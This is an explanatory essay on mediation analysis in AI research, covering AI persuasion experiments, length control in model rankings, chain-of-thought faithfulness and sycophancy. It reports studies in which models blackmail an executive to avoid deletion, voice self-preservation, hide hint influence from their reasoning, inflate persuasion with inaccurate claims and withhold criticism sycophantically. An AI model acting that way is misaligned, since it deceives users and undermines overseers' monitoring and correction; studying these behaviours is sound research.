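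*The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* recommends a more modest approach called implicit mediation analysis. The researcher randomly assigns several versions of the treatment, each with different ingredients, and sees which work. This doesn't give a proportion mediated, but it avoids treating a measured feature as if it had been randomly assigned.

### Claims across eight random prompts

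*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind. The researchers had 19 language models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Each model received one of eight prompts at random. Seven recommended particular approaches, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or presenting many facts, and the eighth was only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. GPT-4o then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages.

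The prompt asking for facts moved attitudes the most, by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt, and it produced the most claims. The researchers averaged the number of claims and the attitude after the conversation for each prompt in each round of the study. Across these averages, the correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.99. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (0.23 to 0.38).

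This is much better evidence than a comparison of individual conversations. A curious reader may draw out more claims and also be easier to persuade, but curious readers were equally likely to get each prompt. Still, the slope of 0.30 is the effect of a claim only if the prompts affected readers through claims alone, or if their other effects were unrelated to the number of claims. But a model that tells stories differs from one that lists statistics in much more than its number of claims.

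If claims were the only route, the eight prompts would lie on one line, apart from sampling error. The correlation of 0.76 already allows for sampling error, so it suggests that other routes exist, but the interval is too wide to show how important they are.

The study also randomized a second way of increasing persuasion. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how persuasive a reply would be, generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. With open models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 points and the number of claims by 1.15. Hackenburg and colleagues cite this as further evidence that making more claims increases persuasion, because both increased. But at 0.30 points per claim, 1.15 claims account for only about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. The reward model must have selected mainly for something else, unless the claims in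 its chosen replies were several times as persuasive as usual.

Larger changes fit the slope better. In the 500 conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, prompt and training, the AI made 22.1 claims, compared with an average of 5.6. The slope predicts a gain of 5.0 points, and the actual gain was 6.5. The researchers estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasion between randomized conditions overall, and 75% among models that AI companies had trained for general use. These figures are shares of variation explained, not proportions mediated, so they include the influence of anything else correlated with the number of claims.

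### Accuracy as a by-product

Prompts and training that made the AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. Overall, the fact-checking model rated 81% of claims accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the rate was 62% with the prompt asking for facts and 78% with the others. For GPT-4.5, it was 56% with the facts prompt and 70% with the others in one study, and 72% and 82% in another.

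The researchers tested whether false claims persuade people by telling one version of Llama to use fabricated information. A simple mediation analysis might suggest that they do, because the most persuasive prompt produced more of them. The instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points, while persuasion fell by 0.7 points, which was not significant. Across conditions, the number of inaccurate claims also didn't predict more persuasion once the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims.

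Both results suggest that inaccuracy is a by-product of making many claims. The direct test is weak, though, because the instruction to fabricate barely changed how much the model fabricated. The later experiments with debaters offer some support for this explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and that the share of inaccurate claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with readers' sense that their partner had made things up. Readers may have responded to the claims without being able to tell which were true.

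### Holding the AI to human length and speed

In the 2026 experiments, which included 56 elite debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues used regression and limits on the AI to look for the source of its lead over humans. The regression predicted each reader's final attitude from the logarithm of the number of claims and an indicator for AI or human. Before this adjustment, the AI led the groups of laypeople and debaters by about 4 to 8 points. After it, the difference between AI and humans was 0.9 points, with an interval from 3.0 points in one direction to 1.1 in the other. When the analysis included a version of the AI with limits on the length and speed of its responses, the difference was 1.4 points and had the opposite sign.

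The paper labels this coefficient "human", so it is probably the humans' score minus the AI's. If so, when both make the same number of claims, the AI is 0.9 points ahead without the limited AI in the data and 1.4 points behind with it. Neither difference is significant, but the first interval includes AI leads of up to 3 points that the number of claims doesn't explain. The first estimate also relies on extrapolation, because the unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the debaters made only a few.

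To create the limited AI, the researchers added a delay averaging 92 seconds before each reply and told the models to write about as much per message as the debaters had in the first study. The models followed the word limit only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the target every day. If Ē is the debaters' average length, p the share of the data already collected and M̄ the AI's average so far, the new target is:

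(Ē − p × M̄) / (1 − p)

For example, if the goal is 51 words and the AI's messages have averaged 60 words halfway through, the new target is (51 − 30)/0.5 = 42 words. This procedure matched the average length but not the length of each message.

43 of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have said at any point. The unrestricted AI still beat them by 4.1 points (2.5 to 5.7), while the capped AI's lead was 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6).

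| | Unrestricted AI | Capped AI | Coached debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 294 | 51 | 61 |
| Time before a reply | under 1 second | 92 seconds | about 95 seconds |
| Replies per conversation | 6.5 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Words per conversation | 1,900 | 330 | 290 |
| Claims per conversation | 37 | 12 | 4.6 |
| Claims per 100 words | 1.9 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Lead over coached debaters, in points | 4.1 | 0.0 | |

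(The unrestricted AI's message length and the debaters' reply time come from the first study. The number of claims and words per message for coached debaters follow from their reported increases of 1.6 claims, or 54%, and 9.8 words, or 19%. The words per conversation and claims per 100 words are approximate products and ratios of the other rows.)

The researchers randomly assigned readers to the capped or unrestricted AI, so we can be confident that the cap caused the loss of about 4 points. The capped AI's persuasiveness is also close to the hybrid outcome Y(1,M(0)), the result for an AI that writes as much and as quickly as a human. If the mediator is length and speed together, nearly all of the AI's lead over the coached debaters is indirect. The indirect share is slightly smaller for the uncoached debaters, whose length the researchers used to set the cap. Coaching raised the debaters'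 persuasiveness by an estimated 1.0 point, so the capped AI was probably still about 1 point ahead of the uncoached debaters, down from roughly 5.

### Was it the claims?

The cap changed the number of words, the delay and the number of claims together, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. Hackenburg and colleagues think the claims did, partly because of how readers rated the AI. The cap lowered ratings of argument strength and of how much readers had learned by about 11.8 points each. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only about half as much, and readers found the AI more human. This pattern fits a loss of information. But readers gave these ratings after the conversation, and someone who has just changed their mind may rate the arguments as stronger for that reason. Readers might also rate the arguments in longer messages as stronger, whatever the messages contain.

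The researchers also report that the average number of claims explains 89% of the variation in persuasion between groups of human persuaders. However, these two studies had only four such groups, and a fit this good to four points would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

Coaching provides a separate test, since it increased the debaters' claims by 54%. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. The test had little power, so this small gain is weak evidence at most against claims as a mediator. The slope from the 2025 study predicts a gain of 0.5 points from 1.6 more claims. If each doubling of claims has the same effect, the cap implies 2.6 points per doubling and therefore 1.6 points for the coached debaters. The interval includes both predictions as well as zero.

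The tie between the capped AI and the coached debaters is harder to explain. They wrote similar amounts at similar speeds, but the AI made about 2.6 times as many claims. At 2.6 points per doubling in the number of claims, the AI should have won by 3.6 points, which is well outside the interval of −1.7 to 1.6.

If every claim added the same amount, the number of claims could explain the capped AI's result but not the differences among humans. The cap reduced the AI's claims by 25 and its persuasive effect by 4.2 points, or 0.17 points per claim. At that rate, the capped AI's 7 extra claims would add only 1.2 points, which is consistent with the interval. But the uncoached debaters made only about 3 claims per conversation, so they made at most about 3 more than ordinary laypeople. Those extra claims would add at most about half a point, and the debaters were 3.6 points more persuasive.

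On either assumption, something besides the number of claims must matter. The debaters' claims may have been better, since the debaters had spent weeks preparing and had chosen the issues themselves. The debaters may also have been better at answering objections, which would offset the AI's greater number of claims. Another possibility is that words and delay matter more than claims. In the table, the capped AI and the debaters are similar in words and delay and equally persuasive, while the unrestricted AI differs greatly in both and is more persuasive.

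Delay could matter because a reader who waits a minute and a half for each reply may lose interest. Readers stayed just as long with the capped AI as with the unrestricted one (6.4 and 6.5 turns), but they may have paid less attention. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest another possibility, that long and rapid messages leave people less time to think of counterarguments. They would then expect the AI's effect to fade faster than the humans', but it didn't. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (14% remaining) and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4 (5% remaining). This comparison of percentages is imprecise because the humans' remaining effect was not distinguishable from zero.

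A further experiment could separate these explanations by varying message length, delay and number of claims independently. One group could receive 294-word messages after a 92-second wait, and another 51-word messages at once. A third could receive long, fast messages with only one claim each, filled out with questions and general reasoning. The third group's messages would still differ in content as well as number of claims, so a fourth group might receive the same claims without the filler. If the number of claims explains the effect, long messages with few claims should persuade no better than short messages with the same number.

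### Length and style in model rankings

A similar problem affects public rankings of language models. People and automated judges tend to prefer longer answers, so a model might rise in a ranking by writing more. The usual remedy is to control for length with regression.

AlpacaEval, an automatic ranking, introduced a length-controlled score in 2024. A judge model compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. A logistic regression then predicts the log-odds of winning from the identity of the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. The score is the average predicted win rate with the difference in length set to zero. If we treat the choice of model as the treatment and length as the mediator, the score estimates a controlled direct effect.

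The developers tested the adjustment with the kind of experiment described above, using prompts to make responses longer or shorter. A GPT-4 model won 50% of comparisons with itself by definition. It won 64.3% when told to be verbose and 22.9% when told to be concise. With length control, these figures became 51.6% and 41.9%. The adjustment removed most of the benefit of verbosity, but the concise version still scored about 8 points below the 50% baseline. Either the regression corrected too little, or the instruction to be concise made the model leave out something useful.

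Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two anonymous answers, introduced style control in the same year. This adds the differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages to the regression that ranks the models. Length had by far the largest coefficient. In 2025 the site made style-controlled scores the default for its main text ranking.

These adjustments remove too much if length is part of quality. Suppose voters care only about useful points, and each point takes 30 words and adds 0.2 to the log-odds of winning. Model A makes 6 points per answer and model B makes 4, so model A's answers are 60 words longer, and it wins 60% of the time because they are better. Since length rises in step with the number of useful points, a regression that omits that number attributes model A's whole advantage to length and gives an adjusted win rate of 50%. The data would be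 the same if model A had padded its answers and voters simply liked long text, and in that case the adjustment to 50% would be correct.

Counting useful points would help, but only as far as a judge could count them accurately. Another option is to give every model the same word limit, as the persuasion researchers did, before people vote. A model that writes well under a limit can then drop its weakest points and keep its best, as the capped AI may have done when it made nearly twice as many claims per hundred words. A regression on unrestricted answers doesn't give the model that chance.

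## Written reasoning as a mediator of the model's own answer

Mediation analysis is better justified when the reader of a text is the model that wrote it. A human reader's response depends on their curiosity and prior knowledge as well as the text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and because its weights are the same in every run, the probabilities for each token depend only on the tokens before it. If the mediator is the whole chain of thought, the answer therefore depends only on the prompt, the reasoning and chance, so no unmeasured variable can influence both the reasoning and the answer.

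Researchers can also produce hybrid outcomes directly, without the mediation formula, by putting the reasoning from one prompt after a different prompt and letting the model answer. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024), an early application of this idea, measured the direct effect by changing the problem while keeping the reasoning fixed, and the indirect effect by changing the reasoning.

### Computing the two effects

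Suppose a researcher wants to know how a hint in favour of option B changes a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The procedure has five steps:

1. Sample 100 chains of thought from the question without the hint and 100 from the question with it.
2. Put every chain after both versions of the question, which gives 400 pairs.
3. For each pair, record the probability that the model gives to B as its final answer.
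4. Average the probabilities for each of the four combinations of question and reasoning.
5. Subtract the averages to get the effects, then repeat for many questions and average the results.

The averages for one question might look like this:

| | Reasoning from the question without the hint | Reasoning from the question with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Question without the hint | 10% | 45% |
| Question with the hint | 25% | 80% |

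The total effect is 80 − 10 = 70 percentage points. The direct effect is 25 − 10 = 15 points, because the hint alone raises the probability of B from 10% to 25%. The indirect effect as Pearl defines it is 45 − 10 = 35 points. These two add up to 50 points, and the other 20 come from the interaction between the hint and the reasoning. For instance, the reasoning may contain a weak argument for B that changes the model's answer only if a professor also seems to support B. Measured with the hint present, the indirect effect is 80 − 25 = 55 points. The proportion mediated is therefore 50% or 79%, depending on which definition of the indirect effect is used.

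The direct effect includes any influence the hint has on how the model interprets the reasoning, because the hint stays in the prompt while the model processes that reasoning.

### Where the advantage ends

This protection from confounding applies only to the reasoning as a whole. If the mediator is a single feature, such as length, the rest of the text can confound its effect on the answer. Suppose a model misreads a question in half of its attempts. When it does, it repeats itself for 800 words and gets the answer right 20% of the time. Otherwise it writes 300 words and is right 90% of the time. Longer reasoning is then correlated with more errors, but stopping the model at 300 words would not undo the misreading. Adjusting for the question doesn't help either, because every attempt has the same prompt.

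In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, decide whether to interview job applicants. When its reasoning contained "Therefore, the answer is no", the decision was no 99% of the time. But the sentence itself had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the decision.

Pairing can also create text that the model would hardly ever write. Reasoning from a hinted question might include the claim that the professor is probably right, which makes no sense after a question that mentions no professor. The model will still produce an answer, but it may be weak evidence of how the model normally behaves.

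Macar and colleagues tested how much the source of a sentence inserted into a model's reasoning matters. They used a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns that an executive is about to delete it and is having an affair. The models sometimes threatened to expose the affair. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern and similar thoughts into the reasoning. Sentences written by hand, by other models or by the same model in other contexts mostly had effects close to zero. Sentences the model itself produced at that point, which the researchers selected for the same kind of meaning, had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

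The models often ignored or quickly overwrote the foreign sentences, so transplanted text can have a small effect simply because it didn't fit. The models' own sentences may also have addressed the details of the case better, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fit. Researchers who transplant whole chains could at least report how much less probable each chain is under its new prompt than under its original one.

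### Hints that the reasoning never mentions

Zaman and Srivastava ran their hint experiments in response to a dispute about whether a chain of thought explains a model's answer. Several earlier studies added a hint to a question and looked at the cases where the model switched to the hinted option. They classified reasoning that didn't mention the hint as unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. Zaman and Srivastava reproduced this result in three small models, where at least 80% of the switched answers came with reasoning that failed this test. They object that the reasoning may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since it can leave out one cause and still accurately describe others.

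The three small models were Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma 3 4B. They answered questions from ARC-Easy and OpenbookQA, which cover school science, and from StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions that take several steps. The researchers also tested Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-32B on the last two datasets. They used three kinds of hint:

- **Professor:** a remark that a Stanford professor favours an option.
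- **Metadata:** a tag in the prompt that gives the answer.
- **Black squares:** marks beside the correct options in the worked examples and beside the hinted option in the question.

One question asked what kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without a hint, the model reasoned that the path must be "complete" and chose "closed". With metadata hinting at "open", it reasoned that the path must be "unobstructed" and chose "open". The second chain of reasoning never mentions the metadata, but its wording leads to the hinted answer.

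The mediation analysis covers chains like this one, which don't mention the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect on the probability of the hinted answer was significantly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets. It was larger than the direct effect for Llama-3-8B on StrategyQA and OpenbookQA, but significantly smaller for Gemma on OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy. The direct effect was usually the larger of the two with metadata, while the indirect effect usually was with black squares. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that metadata reveals the answer, so the model relies less on the reasoning.

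They also conclude that reasoning can work by suppressing the other options. The indirect effect exceeded the direct effect more often when they measured the fall in the other options' combined probability than when they measured the rise in the hinted option's probability. The two measures can differ because the probabilities cover every token in the model's vocabulary, not just the options. If the other options lose 30 percentage points and the hinted one gains 20, the remaining 10 have gone to tokens that aren't options, such as a line break. Part of this result could therefore reflect how the model formats its answer.

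Qwen-3-32B had negative indirect effects with the metadata hint on both datasets, meaning that the reasoning it wrote with the hint made the hinted answer less likely when the hint was absent. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that reasoning may play a suppressive role in such models. The fall in probability can't be larger than the hinted option's initial probability, which was probably low because the researchers always hinted at an option that the model had rejected.

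The sign of the indirect effect could also be different with the hint present. Suppose the hinted option has a probability of 10% at first, 6% with the new reasoning alone, 30% with the hint alone and 85% with both. Pearl's indirect effect is −4 percentage points, but the same reasoning adds 55 points when the hint is present. Zaman and Srivastava report only Pearl's version, so their results don't rule this out.

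Their other main argument is that models often mention the hint if they get more attempts. They sampled 128 chains per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains that led to the hinted answer would acknowledge the hint. For Gemma with the professor hint, this chance was close to 90% at k = 16. However, a model that acknowledges the hint in only 13% of its chains would reach 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 89%. The chance rises with k whenever a model sometimes acknowledges the hint, so we can learn little from the rise about the chains that don't. For the black squares and metadata hints, the chance stayed nearly flat in most of the small models, which may only mean that they rarely mention such hints.

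A language model judged whether each chain acknowledged the hint. It agreed with human labels on 80 of 100 chains, but its precision was 36% and its recall 31%. By these figures, people marked 16 chains as acknowledging the hint and the judge marked 14, with 5 in common. The judge's overall rate of acknowledgement is therefore roughly right, but its label on any particular chain is unreliable. Always answering "no" would have matched the human labels more often, on 84 chains. Zaman and Srivastava repeated some of their other tests on chains without any hint-related words, and their conclusions held.

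The results also depend on what counts as mentioning a hint. With the professor hint on OpenbookQA, the judge found that Qwen-3-32B failed to acknowledge the hint in 55 of the 84 cases where it switched its answer. But all of the model's chains contained hint-related words, so the mediation analysis had no cases to use. The judge counted a hint as acknowledged only if the reasoning said that it influenced the answer, and the model could discuss the professor's opinion without saying that.

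The mediation results are good evidence against the view that unacknowledged hints always bypass the reasoning, but they don't show that the reasoning is an adequate explanation of the answer. Someone who read the argument about the unobstructed path would understand how the model got to "open", but would not learn that a tag in the prompt had led the model to make that argument. That omission is the main problem for anyone monitoring a model for hidden influences, however large the indirect effect is.

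### The line that states the answer

Written reasoning usually ends with an answer, as it does in all the examples that Zaman and Srivastava print. Transplanting a chain of reasoning also transplants the answer, and the model may copy it. A large indirect effect would then not show whether the earlier steps matter.

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found this problem in corruption studies, which introduce errors into part of a chain of reasoning and measure how much accuracy falls. In one experiment, Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B worked solutions to school maths problems, with numbers and operations changed in one third of the solution at a time. The solutions first included the final line "The answer is X" and then omitted it. Without any solution, the model got 6% of the problems right.

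| Part with errors | Accuracy with the answer line in the original | Accuracy with the answer line removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96% |
| First third | 98% | 94% |
| Middle third | 97% | 90% |
| Last third | 21% | 92% |

When the chain includes the answer line, only the last third seems to matter. Without that line, errors in the last third lower the score by 4 points instead of 76, and errors in the middle lower it slightly more. This experiment repeats the method of an influential 2023 study by Tamera Lanham and colleagues, and Garcia concludes that such studies may mostly detect where a chain states its answer.

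Another experiment varied the reasoning and the answer line separately:

| Reasoning | Answer line | Accuracy, Qwen 2.5-3B | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 99% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

Garcia emphasises that wrong reasoning hardly affects accuracy when the answer line is correct. But when the answer line is wrong, correct reasoning raises accuracy by 38 points in the smaller model and 31 in the larger one. The reasoning and the answer line interact, so a single figure for the importance of reasoning would be misleading.

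The position of the wrong answer also matters. Qwen 2.5-7B (7 billion parameters) followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when it came at the end of the reasoning, but only 2% of the time when it came in a header before the question. In the same format, the 14B version followed a wrong final line 6% of the time and the 32B version 1%. These figures depend on the wording, since the 7B model followed a more forceful final line every time. Models of the same size also differ, as the newer Qwen3-14B followed the wrong line 48% of the time. Garcia didn't test any model larger than 32B.

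We can describe these results as mediation within the chain, where the steps affect an answer line and the answer line affects the final answer. Corrupting the steps but leaving the answer line unchanged measures only the steps' direct effect on the final answer, which bypasses the line. This effect can be close to zero even if the model could not have found the answer without the steps.

Garcia's own evidence supports this reading. When Qwen 2.5-3B wrote its own reasoning and had to answer early, it was right 2% of the time after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% after the full chain. The model's accuracy therefore depended on the steps while it was writing them, and it relied on the answer line mainly when reading a chain that was already complete.

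The hint experiments also give the model a finished chain, and their three small models are in the size range where Garcia found that answer lines had the strongest effect. The indirect effects in these experiments may therefore come partly from copying the chain's answer. Copying would also make the direct effects smaller, because the model sees the hint together with a chain that states a different answer. But copying can't be the whole explanation, since the direct effect was often larger with the metadata hint.

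Removing the answer statements from all the chains before pairing them would help to separate the two explanations, but it can also lower accuracy. When Garcia replaced the answer line with a neutral sentence and left the reasoning intact, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-7B fell from 61% to 27%.

### Causal structures in ordinary and reasoning models

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, used similar interventions to compare ordinary language models with reasoning models, which write a long passage of thinking before their explanation. They replaced the explanation with randomized reasoning to test whether it affects the answer. They then kept the reasoning fixed and added a remark such as "I think the answer is w", where w is wrong, to test whether the instruction affects the answer directly. Five models of each kind did six tasks in arithmetic, mathematics and logic, giving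 30 results per kind.

| Structure | Does the reasoning affect the answer? | Does the biased remark affect it? | Ordinary models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | Yes | No | 30% | 63% |
| Common cause | No | Yes | 20% | 3% |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes | 23% | 30% |
| Isolation | No | No | 27% | 3% |

Fu and colleagues consider the causal chain ideal because the instruction then affects the answer only through the reasoning. In mediation terms, the instruction has an indirect effect on the answer but no direct effect.

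Fu and colleagues attribute the advantage of reasoning models to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which had this training, showed the ideal structure in 10 of 12 results. Three models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning showed it in 9 of 18, the same rate as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model. Each model was tested on only six tasks, and QwQ-32B showed the ideal structure on two more than the imitation-trained model of the same size. Fu and colleagues also followed models during reinforcement learning and found that the causal relationships improved as training continued, which is better evidence for their explanation.

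The labels depend heavily on statistical significance. When DeepSeek-R1 added nine-digit numbers, randomized reasoning cut its accuracy from 99.6% to 27.8%, while the biased remark cut it to 97.8%. Both drops were significant, so this counts as full connection, although the first drop was 40 times as large as the second. On a logic test with 204 questions, randomized reasoning lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 68.6% to 63.7%. This drop wasn't significant, so the result counts as isolation, which Fu and colleagues associate with memorised answers. A larger test might have led to a different label.

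More recent models may depend less on written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining improves models' ability to reason without a written chain, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without one. A larger share of a prompt's effect on the answer could therefore bypass the text.

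### Resampling single sentences

A researcher can measure the effect of one sentence by sampling many continuations from just before it and many from just after it, then comparing the resulting answers. Given the text so far, chance alone determines which sentence the model writes next, so this works like a randomized experiment. It identifies the effect of the whole sentence, not of a feature such as its hedging.

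*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) defines a step's importance as its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning. If s is the text so far and a is the next step, then:

advantage of a = P(outcome | s, a) − P(outcome | s)

The outcome can be whether a continuation reaches the correct answer or whether it reaches the answer that the original chain gave. The second suits questions about faithfulness, because a step can affect what the model does even if it leads to a mistake. If 40 of 100 continuations starting just before a sentence reach the original answer, and 70 of 100 starting just after it do, the advantage is 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 17 to 43.

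The advantages of all the steps add up to the change in the outcome's probability from the start of the chain to the end, because each step begins where the last one finished. Each advantage includes the step's effect through later steps. Mahale isolates the direct effect of a step in an AI agent's work by changing that step and keeping all the later ones as they were, then subtracts this effect from the total to get the mediated part. In a chain with an answer line, most steps would probably have a small direct effect.

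*Thought Anchors* (2025), by several of the same researchers as *Thought Branches*, also measures the effect of one sentence on a later one. It compares how often the later sentence, or one with a similar meaning, appears when the model keeps the earlier sentence with how often it appears when the model resamples it. This is evidence about the arrows between mediators, which parallel models assume are absent. According to the paper, its importance estimates become unreliable when few of the resampled sentences, for example fewer than ten, differ in meaning from the original.

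Removing a sentence once may not remove its content, since the model can write something similar later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly until the content no longer reappeared. They tested this on the blackmail scenario, with 20 chains from each of four reasoning models and 100 continuations per sentence. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", usually disappeared after one to four attempts. Removing them barely changed what the models did. The KL divergence between the outcome distributions was about 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a change of 2 to 4 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome that starts at 50%.

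Macar and colleagues conclude that these statements are more like rationalizations than causes, but they don't regard this as definitive evidence about self-preservation. After the researchers remove a statement from the reasoning, the model can still read about its planned deletion in the prompt, so a motive could affect the decision without appearing in the reasoning. Removing the deletion from the prompt would test the motive itself. Sentences that stated a plan had larger effects, but this is less surprising because a model that can't return to a plan for blackmail is unlikely to carry one out.

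The researchers also used resampling to see where a hint enters the reasoning. They found 40 questions for which a professor's hint raised the hinted answer's frequency by more than 10 points in a 14-billion-parameter model. For each question, they chose one chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the chain's first sentence, then its first two, and so on, sampling 100 continuations each time. The hinted answer usually became more common gradually rather than at a single sentence. Across all their chains, the word "Wait", which often signals that a model is reconsidering, was 30% less common with the hint.

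They call this "nudged reasoning", a genuine process that the hint biases throughout. The gradual pattern supports this description, but the overall rise doesn't measure the hint's indirect effect, because the researchers selected only chains that ended with the hinted answer. A model continuing from a chain that reached the same answer without any hint would also be more likely to give that answer. To estimate the indirect effect, they would need to transplant a random sample of hinted chains, including those that ended with other answers.

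Resampling also has to account for computation. A model that continues from halfway through a long chain benefits from all the tokens it has already written, so it may do better than a model that starts again with a small token budget, even if the first half contains no special insight. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) compared continuing with starting afresh at an equal total budget. It found only 1 cell out of 178 in which any point in the original reasoning had value that fresh computation could not reproduce.

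In their study of job applicants, Macar and colleagues combined resampling with an ordinary mediation model. They gave Qwen3-8B the same eight CVs under names typical of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They sampled 500 chains for each CV and name, grouped the sentences by meaning and used resampling to estimate each group's effect on the decision. Sentences that favoured an interview tended to be more common for Black women than for white men, in line with the bias in the decisions, but the correlation was only 0.25.

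They also fitted a regression for each CV, with the type of name as the treatment and the presence of each kind of sentence as a mediator. On average, the sentences mediated 77.5% of the effect of the name, and the mediation was significant for five of the eight CVs. These regressions don't use the resampled effects. If sentences like "Therefore, the answer is no" are included as a mediator, they will appear to mediate much of the name's effect, although resampling showed that such a sentence has almost no effect. A better estimate would multiply the difference in each kind of sentence's frequency between the types of name by its resampled effect and add up the products, though this would still assume that a sentence has the same effect whichever name is on the CV.

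## Whether a feature of the text is a mechanism

When Qwen3-8B turned down job applicants, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" had almost no effect on its decision, because the earlier text had already determined the outcome. The same sentence could still have a large effect on a recruiter who reads it. So why the model produced certain wording is a separate question from why that wording had its effect.

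A language model influences human readers almost entirely through its text. The quiz takers who chatted with Claude couldn't see its internal workings. They had only its messages, the timing of its replies, and their own beliefs about who was writing. Some property of the text must therefore account for most of Claude's influence, although it may not be one that anybody measured.

When the behaviour is the model's own, a state inside the network might produce both the wording and the behaviour, so that the two are correlated although neither causes the other. For example, Van Koevering and Field suggest that GPT-4 shifts its whole register instead of echoing particular features of a request.

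### Emotional context, hedging and sycophancy

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, measured both wording and conduct. They took 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 400 from a forum for unpopular opinions. Seven models first commented on each post as if a third party had written it, then replied to it as the user's own message. When models had judged the person to be in the wrong, they withheld that judgment in their replies to the person at rates ranging from 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 46.3% (Llama 3.3).

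The researchers then told the models that the user had recently been feeling one of seven emotions. Models withheld criticism more often, by an average of 12.9 percentage points when the user was lonely, 10.3 when distressed and 7.8 when joyful. On the opinion forum, they mostly became more likely to avoid taking a stance.

The wording also changed. Seven emotions and seven models gave 49 comparisons with the neutral condition. Hedges per sentence rose significantly in 35 of them, boosters in 42, and a classifier's empathy score in all 49.

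Whether hedging could explain an effect of emotional context on sycophancy depends on the outcome measured. Responses that disagreed with the user, wholly or partly, contained more hedges than responses that agreed. If the outcome is agreement, the path through hedging would therefore probably have a negative sign. If the outcome is avoiding a stance, the sign could be positive, since Li and colleagues describe noncommittal responses as heavily hedged too. They did no mediation analysis, and they deliberately defined sycophancy by the judgment a response expresses rather than its style.

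Even a clear positive result would not show that hedging causes a model to withhold criticism. Suppose that emotional context raises some internal state by 1 unit, and that each unit adds 1 hedge and 10 percentage points to the chance of withholding criticism, while hedges themselves have no effect on that chance. If the state has a variance of 1 within each condition, and other influences add another 1 to the variance of hedges, the regression coefficient for hedges will be 10 × 1/2 = 5 points per hedge. Hedges will appear to mediate half of the total effect of 10 points, even though removing them would not change how often the model withholds criticism.

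The two questions need different experiments. To test whether hedging affects the model's judgment, a researcher could remove the first hedge while the model is still writing, let it finish, and see whether the judgment changes. To test whether hedging affects readers, the researcher could let the model finish, edit out the hedges, and show each version to some readers. The second experiment could find a large effect even if the first found none, because a reader may take criticism more seriously without "perhaps" in front of it.

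### Three views of mechanism

Definitions from the philosophy of science bear on this dispute. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) quotes William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, who define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler definition from the literature on causality, in which a mechanism is a causal chain from a cause to an effect.

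One view is that features of text are mechanisms at the level where readers act. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that biologists find mechanisms nested within mechanisms. One explanation treats a neuron's firing as a simple activity, while another explains the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither level is uniquely mechanistic, and which matters more depends on the researcher's goal. By this standard, a person who can edit a message but not the network has good reason to explain persuasion by claims and caveats. Another argument for this view is that if two very different networks send a reader the same words at the same moment, the reader can't respond to the difference between the networks.

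This argument supports treating text as a mechanism more strongly than it supports treating word counts as one. A reader processes each "maybe" as part of a particular sentence, whereas a score of 2.9 hedges per hundred words is a statistic about many such parts. The score can stand in for them only if hedges all work in much the same way.

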